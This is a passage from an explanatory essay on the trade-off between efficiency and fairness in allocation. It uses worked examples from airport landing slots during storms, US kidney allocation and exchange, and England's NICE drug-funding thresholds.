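| Proportional fairness | 30 | 10 | 3 | 9% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67.5 | 22.5 | 3 | 20% |
| Max-min fairness | 105 | 35 | 3 | 32% |

A gives up 3 units for each unit B gains, whichever criterion the authority uses. The price of fairness rises only because more hours move. The two numbers are connected:

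price of fairness = (exchange rate − 1) × amount received / largest possible total

A low price can therefore mean that little is lost in each transfer, or that the planner transfers very little.

The exchange rate is the utility some parties give up per unit that others receive. Measured against the total-maximizing solution, it can't be below 1, since the fair solution would then have a higher total than the maximum. It is 1 when the two solutions have the same total. When a planner levels down, nobody gains utility, so the rate is infinite.

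The rate on the last few units can be much worse than the average. Suppose again that each of B's hours after the first 70 is worth half as much. Guaranteeing B 75 units then takes 80 hours and leaves A with 60 units. A gives up 120 units in total for B's gain of 35, a rate of about 3.4, but gives up 30 of those units for B's last 5, a rate of 6. The rate of 6 is the relevant one for deciding whether to raise the guarantee further.

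The rate also doesn't measure how many people share the loss. It is the same whether a hundred people give up one unit each or one person gives up a hundred, so it helps to keep the list of individual changes.

### The leaky bucket

In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*, the economist Arthur Okun described a tax that takes an average of $4,000 from each affluent family, about 9 percent of its income, to help low-income families. There are four times as many low-income families, so each should get $1,000. But the money has to travel in a leaky bucket, and some of it disappears on the way. If 10 percent leaks out, each low-income family gets $900. Okun asked readers how much could leak before they would stop supporting the tax. His own limit in this example was 60 percent.

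A leak corresponds to an exchange rate of 1 / (1 − leak). A leak of 10 percent is a rate of 1.11, and Okun's 60 percent is a rate of 2.5. The nursing authority's rate of 3 is a leak of two-thirds, a little more than Okun would have accepted.

The comparison is imperfect because Okun's bucket carries money. A poor family usually gets more out of a dollar than a rich one does, so total utility can rise even if much of the money is lost in the transfer. If utility is the logarithm of income and the affluent family has nine times the income of the poor one, a planner who cares only about total utility would accept a leak of up to 89 percent on the first dollar. In the example of the towns, the 3 and the 1 already measure benefit, so the leak is a loss of health. Accepting that loss requires the further belief that a unit of health counts for more when it goes to the worse-off town.

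The α-fair criteria give an exact answer to Okun's question. The highest acceptable rate of loss to gain is the ratio between the two parties' utilities raised to the power α. If one income is nine times the other, an α of 0.5 allows a rate of 3, and Okun's limit corresponds to an α of about 0.4. The acceptable leak shrinks as the gap closes, so at a ratio of four the same α allows a rate of only 2. Max-min fairness allows any leak short of 100 percent until the two parties are level.

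### Landing slots in bad weather

When a storm reduces the number of planes an airport can land, some flights have to wait. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has allocated the remaining landing slots through ration-by-schedule, which assigns them in the order of the original schedule. Suppose an airport that normally lands a plane every two minutes can land only one every four, and airline P flies smaller planes than airline Q.

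| Flight | Passengers | Scheduled | Ration-by-schedule | Fewest passenger-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's first | 100 | 8:00 | 8:00 | 8:00 |
| Q's first | 160 | 8:02 | 8:04 | 8:04 |
| P's second | 100 | 8:04 | 8:08 | 8:12 |
| Q's second | 160 | 8:06 | 8:12 | 8:08 |

Both plans have 12 minutes of flight delay because the planes use the same four landing times, but the total passenger delay depends on which plane lands last. It is 1,680 passenger-minutes under ration-by-schedule and 1,440 if Q's second plane lands before P's. Switching from the second plan to ration-by-schedule adds 640 passenger-minutes of delay for Q's passengers and removes 400 for P's. This exchange rate of 1.6 equals the ratio of Q's passengers per plane to P's.

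In real traffic, a late plane delays its next flight, and airspace sectors have capacity limits just as airports do, so the order of flights also affects total delay. Researchers have proposed models that would cut total delay by close to 10 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had put these models into practice, and that one of the main reasons was that they did not account for how the airlines would share the savings.

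They tested what sharing would cost with data from two days of severe weather. The model scheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines between 54 airports. An airline's utility was the number of minutes of delay it saved compared with ration-by-schedule, with a minute in the air counting as one and a half minutes on the ground. These were the results for July 27, 2006, in minutes:

| Airline | Delay under ration-by-schedule | Saved, total-maximizing | Saved, max-min | Difference |
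|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,095 | 1,537.5 | 787.5 | −750 |
| 2 | 8,933 | 0 | 787.5 | +787.5 |
| 3 | 9,531 | 1,800 | 787.5 | −1,012.5 |
| 4 | 9,551 | 0 | 787.5 | +787.5 |
| All | 40,110 | 3,337.5 | 3,150 | −187.5 |

Airlines 1 and 3 give up 1,762.5 minutes and airlines 2 and 4 gain 1,575. That is 1.12 minutes given up for each minute gained, a loss of about the same size as the 10 percent leak in Okun's first example. The price of fairness is only 5.6 percent for the group as a whole, but airline 1 gives up 49 percent of its saving and airline 3 gives up 56 percent.

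The rate is so low because the most each airline could save was almost the same for all four, with differences of around 1 percent. Yet the total-maximizing plan gave all the savings to two airlines and none to the others, and very small advantages determined which two benefited.

Bertsimas and colleagues then counted the delay in passenger-minutes instead. For the same day, in thousands:

| Airline | Saved, total-maximizing | Saved, max-min | Difference |
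|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 81.6 | +81.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 81.6 | +81.6 |
| 3 | 244.8 | 81.6 | −163.2 |
| 4 | 200.8 | 81.6 | −119.2 |
| All | 445.6 | 326.4 | −119.2 |

The price of fairness is 27 percent when the unit is a passenger instead of a flight, with the same storm and planes. The exchange rate is 1.73, meaning that the losing airlines give up 1.73 units of utility for each unit the others gain, a leak of 42 percent. Airline 1 loses when the unit is a flight but gains when it is a passenger, and airline 4 does the reverse.

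Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so cutting a minute of delay from one of their flights saved more passenger-minutes. This difference explains most of the exchange rate. The rate stays between 1.7 and 1.8 on each step as α rises from 0 to 0.5, 1, 2 and infinity, so Airlines 3 and 4 lose about the same amount for every passenger-minute the others gain.

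The study's other day, May 13, 2005, had a different pattern and shows that a party in the middle can lose more under a mild fairness rule than under a strict one. Counted in flights, the total-maximizing plan saved 2,250 minutes for airline 4, 990 each for airlines 2 and 3, and none for airline 1. Max-min fairness saved 967.5 minutes for each airline, so airline 4 gave up 1,282.5 minutes and airlines 2 and 3 only 22.5 each. With the milder α of 0.5, they gave up 127.5 minutes each, because airline 4 still kept a large share and part of what airline 1 received came from airlines 2 and 3.

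Equal savings in minutes can also be unequal as shares of each airline's delay. On the July day, the 787.5 minutes each airline saved was 8.8 percent of airline 2's delay and 6.5 percent of airline 1's. The gap was wider for passengers. Airline 2's passengers waited 10.7 percent less and airline 3's only 6.3 percent less, so a rule that gives airlines equal savings may benefit their passengers unequally.

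Later research has mostly confirmed that fairness between airlines sacrifices little efficiency when delay is counted by flight. Bertsimas and Shubham Gupta developed a system in which airlines swap slots to even out delays, and Bertsimas told MIT News that "the price of fairness is small". *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*, a study of Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, compared counting by flight with counting by passenger and found that passenger delay responds more strongly to optimization. It recommends including passengers when assigning delay. That would increase the possible savings in delay, but sharing them equally would also sacrifice more efficiency.

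Researchers don't always treat airlines as the parties. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) describes a method for relieving crowded sectors of airspace. Adding a step to minimize departure delay raised the Gini coefficient of delay across sectors from about 0.58 to 0.75. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between less delay and more equal delay. But airlines and passengers bear the delay, not sectors, and a higher Gini coefficient doesn't show that delay rose in any sector. Identifying who lost utility would require the change in delay for each airline or passenger.

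Besides fairness, old control systems are an obstacle to using such models. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) cites several newer models that balance delay against fairness across airlines, and notes that most work in the field assigns delay flight by flight. Putting flight-by-flight assignment into operation would mean rebuilding, testing and certifying the old systems.

### Why efficient parties pay

The exchange rates in these examples all arise because a total-maximizing planner gives each unit of a resource to the party that gets the most out of it, until that party reaches a limit. Any other allocation must move some of the resource to parties that get less out of it. If the party losing the resource needs *c* units of it for one unit of utility and the party receiving it needs *d*, the exchange rate is *d*/*c*.

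| Case | Who pays | Who gains | Why the gainer costs more | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing hours | Town A | Town B | An hour yields a third as much | 3 |
| Chain of three data links | Short flows | Long flows | Each unit uses all three links | 3 |
| Solar panels, two houses | Near house | Far house | Each kilowatt raises the voltage twice as much | 2 |
| Flight delay, July 2006 | Airlines 1 and 3 | Airlines 2 and 4 | Small differences on the day | 1.12 |
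| Passenger delay, July 2006 | Airlines 3 and 4 | Airlines 1 and 2 | Fewer passengers per flight | 1.73 |

The parties that give up utility are those that gain the most from each unit of resources, and they aren't always the well-off ones. A village without clean water may gain far more from a new well than a rich suburb would from the same money. The plan that maximizes total utility then favors the village, so a floor on the village's utility isn't binding. A floor for the worst-off lowers total utility only when they gain less than others would from the same resources.

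Whether it is fair to take utility from the party that gains more from the same resources depends partly on why it gains more. Town A's patients live close together by luck. An airline with many passengers per flight may fly from bigger cities, or it may have worked hard to fill its planes. In the second case, max-min fairness in passenger-minutes takes delay savings from the airline because it is well managed, and over many storms that weakens its incentive to manage well. A planner who wants to avoid this can count flights instead, but that ignores how many people are waiting on each.

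### Choosing a baseline

Which airlines give up minutes depends on the baseline. Airlines 1 and 3 give up 1,762.5 minutes under max-min fairness only if the baseline is the total-maximizing plan, which was never carried out, so they never had those savings. If the baseline is max-min fairness, choosing the total-maximizing plan takes 1,575 minutes from airlines 2 and 4 and gives 1,762.5 to the others. (The price of efficiency also uses this baseline, to measure the worst-off party's loss.) If the baseline is ration-by-schedule, the method actually used, no airline loses under either plan, and max-min fairness leaves each one 787.5 minutes better off.

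This objection is right about the word "cost", but the trade-off remains. The two plans differ by 187.5 minutes whatever the baseline, and each airline still does better under one plan than under the other. The baseline determines who counts as a loser, and therefore who can complain and who might be owed compensation.

Who gives up utility also depends on how far current practice is from the Pareto frontier. In remarks reproduced in Equitable Growth's *The Brookings-Okun Event*, the economist Justin Wolfers accepts that equality and efficiency conflict, but suggests that Okun emphasized the conflict because economists of that time were confident that the economy was fairly close to its frontier. Ration-by-schedule is well inside the frontier, so a fairer plan can also be better for all four airlines.

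Using current practice as the baseline also has drawbacks. Promising that nobody will end up below it adds another constraint, which can be binding. In the example of the four planes, letting Q's second plane land before P's reduces total delay by 240 passenger-minutes but adds 400 for P's passengers, so the promise rules it out. Bertsimas and colleagues build the same promise into their model by allowing only utilities of zero or more.

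The parties will also argue about which baseline to use. Suppose two airlines each had 100 daily flights at an airport last summer, and this summer the first plans 110 and the second 150, but the regulator allows only 220 in total. If the regulator divides these in proportion to last summer's flights, each airline gets 110, and the second airline makes all 40 cuts. If it divides them in proportion to this summer's plans, the first airline cuts 17 flights and the second cuts 23.

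Chicago O'Hare had a dispute of this kind in 2026. Airlines had published summer schedules with more than 3,080 flights on peak days, and the FAA capped the number at 2,708. As DLA Piper's *FAA issues final scheduling limitations order at Chicago O'Hare for Summer 2026* (2026) explains, the FAA divided the cap in proportion to each airline's approved schedule for summer 2025. United wanted it to use the list of slots for summer 2026, published the previous November, citing earlier cases at O'Hare and Newark in which the FAA had started from current schedules.

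The FAA replied that in those cases it was dealing with delays already under way, and that the 2026 list accounted for the runways but not the taxiways. It also said that using planned schedules as the baseline would give airlines a reason to submit unrealistic ones, an objection that would apply to any such rule. According to Aviation Week's *United Scales Back O'Hare Schedule Under FAA Limits*, American and United had been adding flights to compete for market share, so the FAA had practical grounds for this concern.

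The choice moved most of the burden to United. Fortune (2026) reported that American told its employees it would have to cut at most 40 arrivals and departures a day, while United might have to cut more than 200. The United figure is a competitor's estimate, and United gave none of its own. The FAA (2026) later moved the start of the order from May 17 to June 2 to give airlines time to rearrange their crews, and the Department of Transportation has since extended the limits through October 30, 2027. An old baseline protects against padded schedules, but it gets harder to defend each year because an airline that has gained customers still gets only its 2025 share.

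### Compensating the losers

Another objection is that the planner should maximize the total and then remedy inequality by having the winners compensate the losers. In the four-plane example, the order that is better for passengers overall saves Q's passengers 640 minutes and delays P's by an extra 400. If a passenger-minute is worth the same amount of money to both airlines, Q could pay P for 500 minutes, and both would be better off than under ration-by-schedule.

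In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test for whether a change that hurts some people is an improvement. In Kaldor's version, it is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give up the change. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on imported grain in 1846, which lowered the price of food and hurt landowners. The government could have compensated the landowners out of the gains, but Kaldor thought that whether it should do so was a political question on which economists have no special authority.

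If compensation really happens, the argument is strong. In the two-town example, suppose A could give B some other benefit instead of nursing hours, with 20 percent lost in the transfer. Starting from 180 and 40, A would give up about 78 units, B would receive 62, and both would end up with 102, compared with 75 each under max-min fairness. The transfer does better than moving the hours as long as it loses less than two-thirds of what A gives up, which is the share lost when the hours are moved.

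But the test requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. Amartya Sen made the standard criticism. If the winners do compensate them, everyone gains and the change already satisfies the Pareto principle, so the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the possibility of compensation does little for the losers. The total-maximizing plan for the towns passes the test even if B gets only its 40 units and no compensation.

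Hicks replied that a society that always chose the larger total would make many such decisions, and the losers in one would often be winners in the next, so nearly everyone would probably be better off in the long run. The airline study allows a small check of this. Counted in flights, the total-maximizing plans saved the four airlines 1,537.5, 990, 2,790 and 2,250 minutes over the two days. Each airline that got nothing on one day got something on the other, although airlines 1 and 2 still got less than the 1,755 minutes that max-min fairness would have given each airline. Counted in passenger-minutes, airlines 1 and 2 got nothing on either day, while airlines 3 and 4 saved over 500,000 each. Losses even out when they fall by chance, but not when they have a lasting cause, such as the size of an airline's planes.

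So compensation usually has to be deliberate, and it isn't always feasible. Health can't be transferred from one person to another, and payments need a payer and a recipient, whom it isn't always possible to identify. Bertsimas and colleagues trace the conflict between efficiency and fairness in many of their examples to the lack of a workable way to pay cash to the parties who lose. Governments can transfer money through taxes, but some of its value is lost in the process. Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* describes a method the economist Nathaniel Hendren developed to calculate this loss. Hendren uses the result to correct the Kaldor–Hicks test, so that a gain to the rich counts only for what it could be worth to the poor after being transferred through the tax system. Gains that go directly to the poor count for more because they avoid this loss.

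Honesty is a further problem. If P receives payment for waiting, P has a reason to exaggerate how much waiting costs. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, generally no procedure can have all of these properties at once:

- every trade that would benefit both sides takes place,
- neither side can gain by misstating its valuation,
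- neither side loses by taking part,
- nobody outside has to subsidize the trade.

Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, looked for a way to compensate airlines without money. When capacity drops, each airline's entitlement shrinks in proportion. Airlines then bid for the remaining slots with credits that can only be used to buy slots later. An airline that takes fewer slots than its entitlement receives credits, and one that takes more pays them. For example, if an airport can handle 45 flights instead of 60, an airline with 10 slots is entitled to 7.5. If it takes 6 and the price is 4 credits a slot, it receives 6 credits. An airline with 14 slots is entitled to 10.5, and if it takes 12, it pays 6 credits.

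Kim and colleagues show that the Myerson–Satterthwaite result also applies here. They replace the condition on subsidies with a ban on creating new credits, which would make everyone else's credits worth less. Their scheme meets this condition and guarantees that nobody loses by taking part, but it gives up some efficiency and some protection against misreporting. In simulations, it lowered the total cost of delays and cancellations compared with an ordinary ground-delay program.

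The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it values credits by what each airline predicts they will buy later, and an airline that expects many storms may be wrong. The credits also go to the airlines, although passengers do much of the waiting. In the United States, a new federal rule may leave delayed passengers with fewer ways to get compensation, according to *Nationwide ground stop* (Weaver, 2026). Even if every airline breaks even over a season, some of its passengers will have waited longer for someone else's benefit and received nothing.

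## Priority for some patients and the cost to others

United knows roughly how many landing slots it lost at O'Hare, but patients who lose out to a priority rule seldom know it, and often the planner couldn't name them either. If a rule moves one person up the list for a kidney, somebody further down waits longer. If a health service pays for an expensive drug, it has less money for other care.

### Turning group shares into points

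According to Cao and colleagues, 43,617 people joined the US waiting list for a kidney in 2021, and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Kidneys from deceased donors arrive one at a time and keep for only about a day, so the national network uses a formula to rank the waiting patients for each kidney. A formula that counted only the life-years a transplant would add would send most kidneys to younger, healthier patients. A planner might therefore require that older patients get at least half of the year's transplants, but that rule doesn't determine who should get each kidney as it arrives.

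*Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, 2013) presents a way to turn such requirements into points. As a simplified example, suppose there are six kidneys and two groups of patients.

| Group | Life-years each patient would gain |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7 |
| 50 and over | 8.5, 7.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 |

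The solution that maximizes total life-years gives five kidneys to the younger group and one to the older, for a total of 58.5. Requiring three for each group lowers the total to 55.5, so the price of fairness is 5 percent. The planner can get the same result without a quota by scoring patients by life-years and adding 3 points for each older patient. The six highest scores are then 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5, 10 and 9.5, and three of them belong to older patients.

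Any bonus between 2.5 and 4.5 life-years would give older patients the same three kidneys as the guarantee. The third older patient gains 6.5 years from a kidney that would have given a younger patient 9, so guaranteeing that kidney lowers the total by 2.5 life-years. Guaranteeing a fourth would lower it by another 4.5. The right bonus is therefore the constraint's shadow price.

Planners don't know which kidneys and patients will arrive next year, so the method uses past records to estimate the shadow price of each fairness constraint. It adds these prices to the life-years, then fits a formula to the result using only criteria that policy makers accept, such as waiting time. In one test, Farias and colleagues used the same criteria and fairness constraints as a point system that US policy makers had recently proposed. Their version added 8 percent more life-years in simulation, so the proposed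 weights produced fewer life-years than the constraints allowed. Loosening some of the constraints raised the gain by as much as 30 percent.

### The 2014 kidney system

The system the United States introduced in December 2014 did not use this formula. It still gives one point for each year of waiting, but now counts the wait from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors were slow to put them on the list. It also offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival, a rule called longevity matching.

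The largest bonuses go to patients who are hard to match. Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave people with antibodies that attack most donors' kidneys. The bonus, measured in points, rises with the share of donors a patient can't accept. Israni, Salkowski and colleagues report in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States* that a patient gets about 2.5 points at 80 percent, 24 at 98 percent and 202 at 100 percent. The network thus ranks someone who can accept 2 donors in 100 as if they had waited 24 years longer. Patients at 98 percent or above also get offers first, at least in their own area.

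Israni and colleagues simulated a year under the old and new rules. Median survival after a transplant rose from 11.8 to 12.65 years, a gain of about 9,130 life-years across 11,000 transplants. Part of that increase arises because recipients are younger under the new rules and would live longer anyway. The median gain from a transplant, compared with staying on the waiting list, rose only from 5.01 to 5.24 years, or about 2,500 life-years across the same number of transplants.

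The simulation also predicted 4.1 percent fewer transplants for people aged 50 to 64 and 2.7 percent fewer for those 65 and over. Actual rates for the oldest group fell much further at first. The table gives transplants per year of active waiting, from *Kidney allocation system KAS data* (2015) by UNOS, the organization that ran the network.

| Age | Before | Months 1–6 | Months 7–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
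| 18–34 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 35–49 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50–64 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 65 and over | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Massie, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Early Changes to Kidney Distribution Under the New Kidney Allocation System*, found that transplant rates, adjusted for patients' other characteristics, rose by 47 percent for people aged 18 to 40 and fell by 24 percent for people over 70. Rates rose by 19 percent for African American patients and 13 percent for Hispanic patients, and fell by 8 percent for everyone else. The overall rate hardly changed.

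As with the airlines, how we judge the cost depends on the baseline. Before 2014, people over 65 got kidneys at a higher rate than young adults. Someone who thinks the young should have had at least equal access would say that older patients lost an advantage they had no claim to.

Older patients also got fewer of the best kidneys. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* (Butler, Perkins and colleagues, 2019) compared people who had transplants before the change with people who had them between May and September 2015.

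| Recipient's age | Got one of the best fifth of kidneys, before | After | Died within two years, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 25.7% | 46.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 46–55 | 19.7% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 56–65 | 16.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| 66 and over | 12.4% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 10.0% |

The rise in deaths is statistically significant only in the two middle groups, at about 15 and 22 more deaths per 1,000 recipients. The new rules also brought in patients who had spent longer on dialysis and were sicker to begin with. When Butler and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the relative increase in the death rate shrank from 48 to 38 percent in the first group and from 47 to 35 percent in the second. The sample covers only five months and leaves out everyone who didn't get a kidney, so it can't show how many people the rules saved from dying on the waiting list. Still, the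 results suggest that a rule aimed at the best fifth of kidneys and the healthiest fifth of patients also affected people in the middle, whom hardly anyone had been discussing.

Hard-to-match patients gained the most. In Butler and colleagues' data, people who can't accept 99 percent or more of donors went from 2.4 to 12.7 percent of recipients. According to the *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report*, the median wait for highly sensitized patients in the United States fell from over 19 years to 3.2. Part of the gain came from a backlog. *Changes in Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation One Year After KAS Implementation* (2016) found that transplants rose sharply and then declined, both for hard-to-match patients and for people who had been on dialysis for ten years or more. The cost to other patients was therefore highest in the first months, when most of the early studies measured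 it.

Extra points don't make more donors compatible, though. Everyone who is incompatible with at least 99.5 percent of donors is treated as 100 percent incompatible, so a patient who could accept one donor in 200 has the same priority as one who could accept one in 10,000. *Beyond CPRA* counted 2,526 candidates who were incompatible with at least 99.9 percent of donors at the start of 2020, and they still had markedly less access to a transplant than average.

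Some of the losses benefited nobody. A kidney for a rare match often has to travel a long way, and the time on ice makes it less likely to work right away. Massie and colleagues found that after the new rules took effect, the share of recipients whose new kidney was slow to start working rose from 24.8 to 29.9 percent. The share of donated kidneys that no hospital used rose from 18.2 to 19.7 percent, and the increase came from lower-quality kidneys. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of these changes was due to the new rules.

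One possible remedy in *Fixing a Mismatch* is to direct weaker kidneys to older patients, for whom five to eight years of a working kidney may be enough. The system directs the best kidneys to the patients who will live longest, but it has no similar way to match weaker kidneys with older patients. A 75-year-old on dialysis could gain from a kidney that would otherwise go to waste, and younger patients would lose nothing.

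### Continuous distribution

The 2014 system sorts patients into categories and uses points only within each one. A patient just outside a category can therefore rank behind someone who is only slightly closer or slightly harder to match. Under continuous distribution, every patient would have one score that combines all the criteria, with a weight on each. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, asked the public to compare the criteria with one another (OPTN, *Kidney report on public AHP prioritization*, 2022). *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and Bertsimas, describes how OPTN worked with researchers at MIT to design such policies.

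Lungs moved to the new method in 2023, but kidneys have not. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that work on the kidney version stopped in July 2025. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had ordered the pause because of allocation out of sequence, in which the organization placing an organ skips patients on the list. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) shows the pause still in force in January 2026, while the agency and the network's board reviewed proposals to fix the problem.

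The practice has grown quickly. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* reports that out-of-sequence or expedited placements made up 0.5 percent of kidney transplants before 2014, 1.5 percent under the 2014 system and 13 percent after the network widened the area for sharing kidneys in 2021. The person placing a kidney has a reason to skip ahead, since the organ may become unusable before the hundredth patient's doctor replies. But the fairness points don't affect who gets that kidney, and the patients who are passed over usually don't find out. According to HRSA (2026), the network also proposed changes to the lung policy in mid-2026 because out-of-sequence lung placements had risen since 2023.

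### Kidney exchange

Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Each swap usually involves no more than three pairs because the operations have to take place at about the same time. Hard-to-match patients do badly under this objective because they fit into few swaps.

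Blood types show why helping them can lower the total. A type O donor can give to anyone, an A donor to A and AB patients, and an AB donor only to AB patients. Suppose the pool has four pairs:

| Pair | Patient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

The patient in pair 1 has antibodies against their donor, so the pair needs an exchange. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way swap. Patient 4 can get a kidney only by swapping with pair 1, which leaves out pairs 2 and 3. Giving patient 4 strict priority therefore results in two transplants instead of three, and patients 2 and 3 go without a kidney so that patient 4 can get one. If a planner instead gives patient 4 extra weight and every other patient a weight of 1, the planner would choose the smaller swap only if patient 4's weight is above 2.

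In *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (2014), John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm calculated how large this loss can be in a big pool. They assumed that any two pairs with compatible blood types have a fixed chance of matching, however many pairs there are. In that model, giving strict priority to hard-to-match patients lowers the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6 percent. In a large pool, a planner can usually replace an easy-to-match patient with a hard-to-match one without losing a transplant, if the two patients have the same blood type and so do their donors. The loss comes from cases like pair 4.

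Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm found larger losses in data from the UNOS exchange than in the theoretical model. Real pools are smaller, and some patients can accept so few donors that the only swap that includes them may block several others. Cao and colleagues cite this study for a small price of fairness, but that result comes from the theoretical model.

Deciding who counts as hard to match is also difficult. OPTN's *KPD Priority Points* notes that some patients with few antibodies and an easily matched blood type seldom get an offer, because the donor they bring is compatible with almost no one. A priority rule based only on the patient's antibodies gives these patients no priority and may even move them further back.

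### Health budgets and the care they displace

When a kidney goes to one patient, another patient on the same list goes without. When a health service funds a new drug, the people who lose could be anywhere in the system. Health economists compare the gains and losses using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, according to a weight based on surveys of how the public values different conditions. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 make 6 QALYs.

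Opponents of QALYs object that a treatment that adds ten years of life counts as 6 QALYs for someone whose disability has a weight of 0.6, but 10 for someone without the disability. Partly for this reason, US law bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides a new drug's extra cost by its extra QALYs and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for about two decades and is now £25,000 to £35,000, following an increase that the British government announced in December 2025 as part of a medicines trade agreement with the United States. The National Health Service (NHS) normally has to fund a recommended drug within three months, and if its budget doesn't grow, the money comes from other care.

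Since 2022, NICE has also given extra weight to severe conditions. It judges severity by the QALYs people lose to the disease under current treatment, both as a number and as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise have expected.

| Weight | QALYs lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 12 | under 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

The higher of the two weights applies. For example, 60-year-olds who could expect 16 more QALYs without the disease and 0.7 with it lose 15.3. That loss alone would give a weight of 1.2, but it is almost 96 percent of those 16 QALYs, so the weight is 1.7. The second test matters for older people because an 80-year-old who can expect only 7 QALYs without the disease can never lose the 12 needed for extra weight under the first test.

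Suppose a drug gives 100 of these 60-year-olds half a QALY each and adds £28,000 per patient to the NHS's costs, or £2.8 million in total. That is £56,000 per QALY, far above the threshold. With the weight, the 50 QALYs count as 85 and the cost per weighted QALY is about £33,000, so NICE could recommend the drug.

Funding the drug means other patients lose the health that £2.8 million would have produced elsewhere in the NHS. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gains one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends at the margin. They compared local areas that spent different amounts and found that budget cuts led to health losses in fields such as respiratory disease, neurology and mental health. At £15,000 per QALY, which is slightly more favourable to the drug, funding it displaces 187 QALYs to gain 50. Other patients lose about 3.7 QALYs for each one gained, which is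 more than the 3 units of benefit town A gave up for each unit town B gained.

The severity weight, which values a QALY for a very sick patient at 1.7 ordinary ones, accounts for only part of this. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from the threshold, because the committee in effect accepts £33,000 per weighted QALY when the NHS could get an ordinary one for £15,000. If the NHS needed £35,000 to produce a QALY elsewhere, the drug would displace 80 QALYs, and a planner who accepted the weight would be right to fund it.

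The weight also applies only to the patients who would get the drug. The displaced QALYs count as 1 each, even if some would have gone to people who are just as ill. Nobody can identify those people, but a planner could estimate how many there are from the areas where care gets worse.

### The estimate for 2000 to 2020

Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied this reasoning to two decades of decisions in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in England during 2000–20* (*The Lancet*, December 2024). They estimated that the drugs NICE recommended gave 19.8 million patients 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. At about £15,000 per QALY, existing NHS services could have produced 5 million QALYs with the same money, so the net effect was a loss of 1.25 million QALYs.

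The result depends heavily on the estimate that the NHS could gain a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so they did more harm than good only if the true figure is below that. At £13,000 the net loss would be 2 million QALYs, and at £30,000 there would be a net gain of 1.25 million. Critics fairly object that these estimates rest on statistical links between local spending and health, which are hard to separate from the effects of other differences between areas. But the published estimates for the NHS are mostly below £20,000, so the doubt is more about the size of the loss than about whether there was one.

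Another objection is that the money might never have gone to other care. If ministers increased the budget because they wanted to pay for new drugs, refusing the drugs would have meant a smaller budget. Companies also pay back part of their sales revenue under agreements with the government, and prices drop when patents expire, so list prices overstate the long-run cost. Both points make the loss smaller, but they apply less to years when the NHS budget was tight and managers had to find the money elsewhere.

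Drug companies add that QALYs leave out benefits such as a return to work, relief for family carers and the research that a market for new drugs encourages. But displaced care has such benefits too, since someone who waits an extra year for a hip replacement may be unable to work and may need care from a daughter. Counting these benefits would favor the drugs only if drugs provide more of them than the care they displace. Drugs are most likely to do so through research, which helps future patients, although England is a small part of the world market.

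### Identified and statistical lives

The patients who would get a new drug have doctors, families and charities that can speak for them. The people who lose care when the NHS pays for the drug are unknown beforehand, and mostly remain unknown afterward. When someone dies after a long wait for heart surgery, nobody can be sure whether a shorter waiting list would have saved them. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1968 that the public will send money to save a named child but hardly react to news that lower taxes will mean worse hospitals and slightly more deaths. Philosophers and economists call the named child an identified life and the unknown people who die statistical lives.

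The preference for identified lives can appear even when people know nothing personal about the recipient. In a 2003 experiment, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein had some participants give money to others who had lost theirs. Participants gave more when a draw had already picked the recipient than when the draw was still to come, although they learned nothing else about the person.

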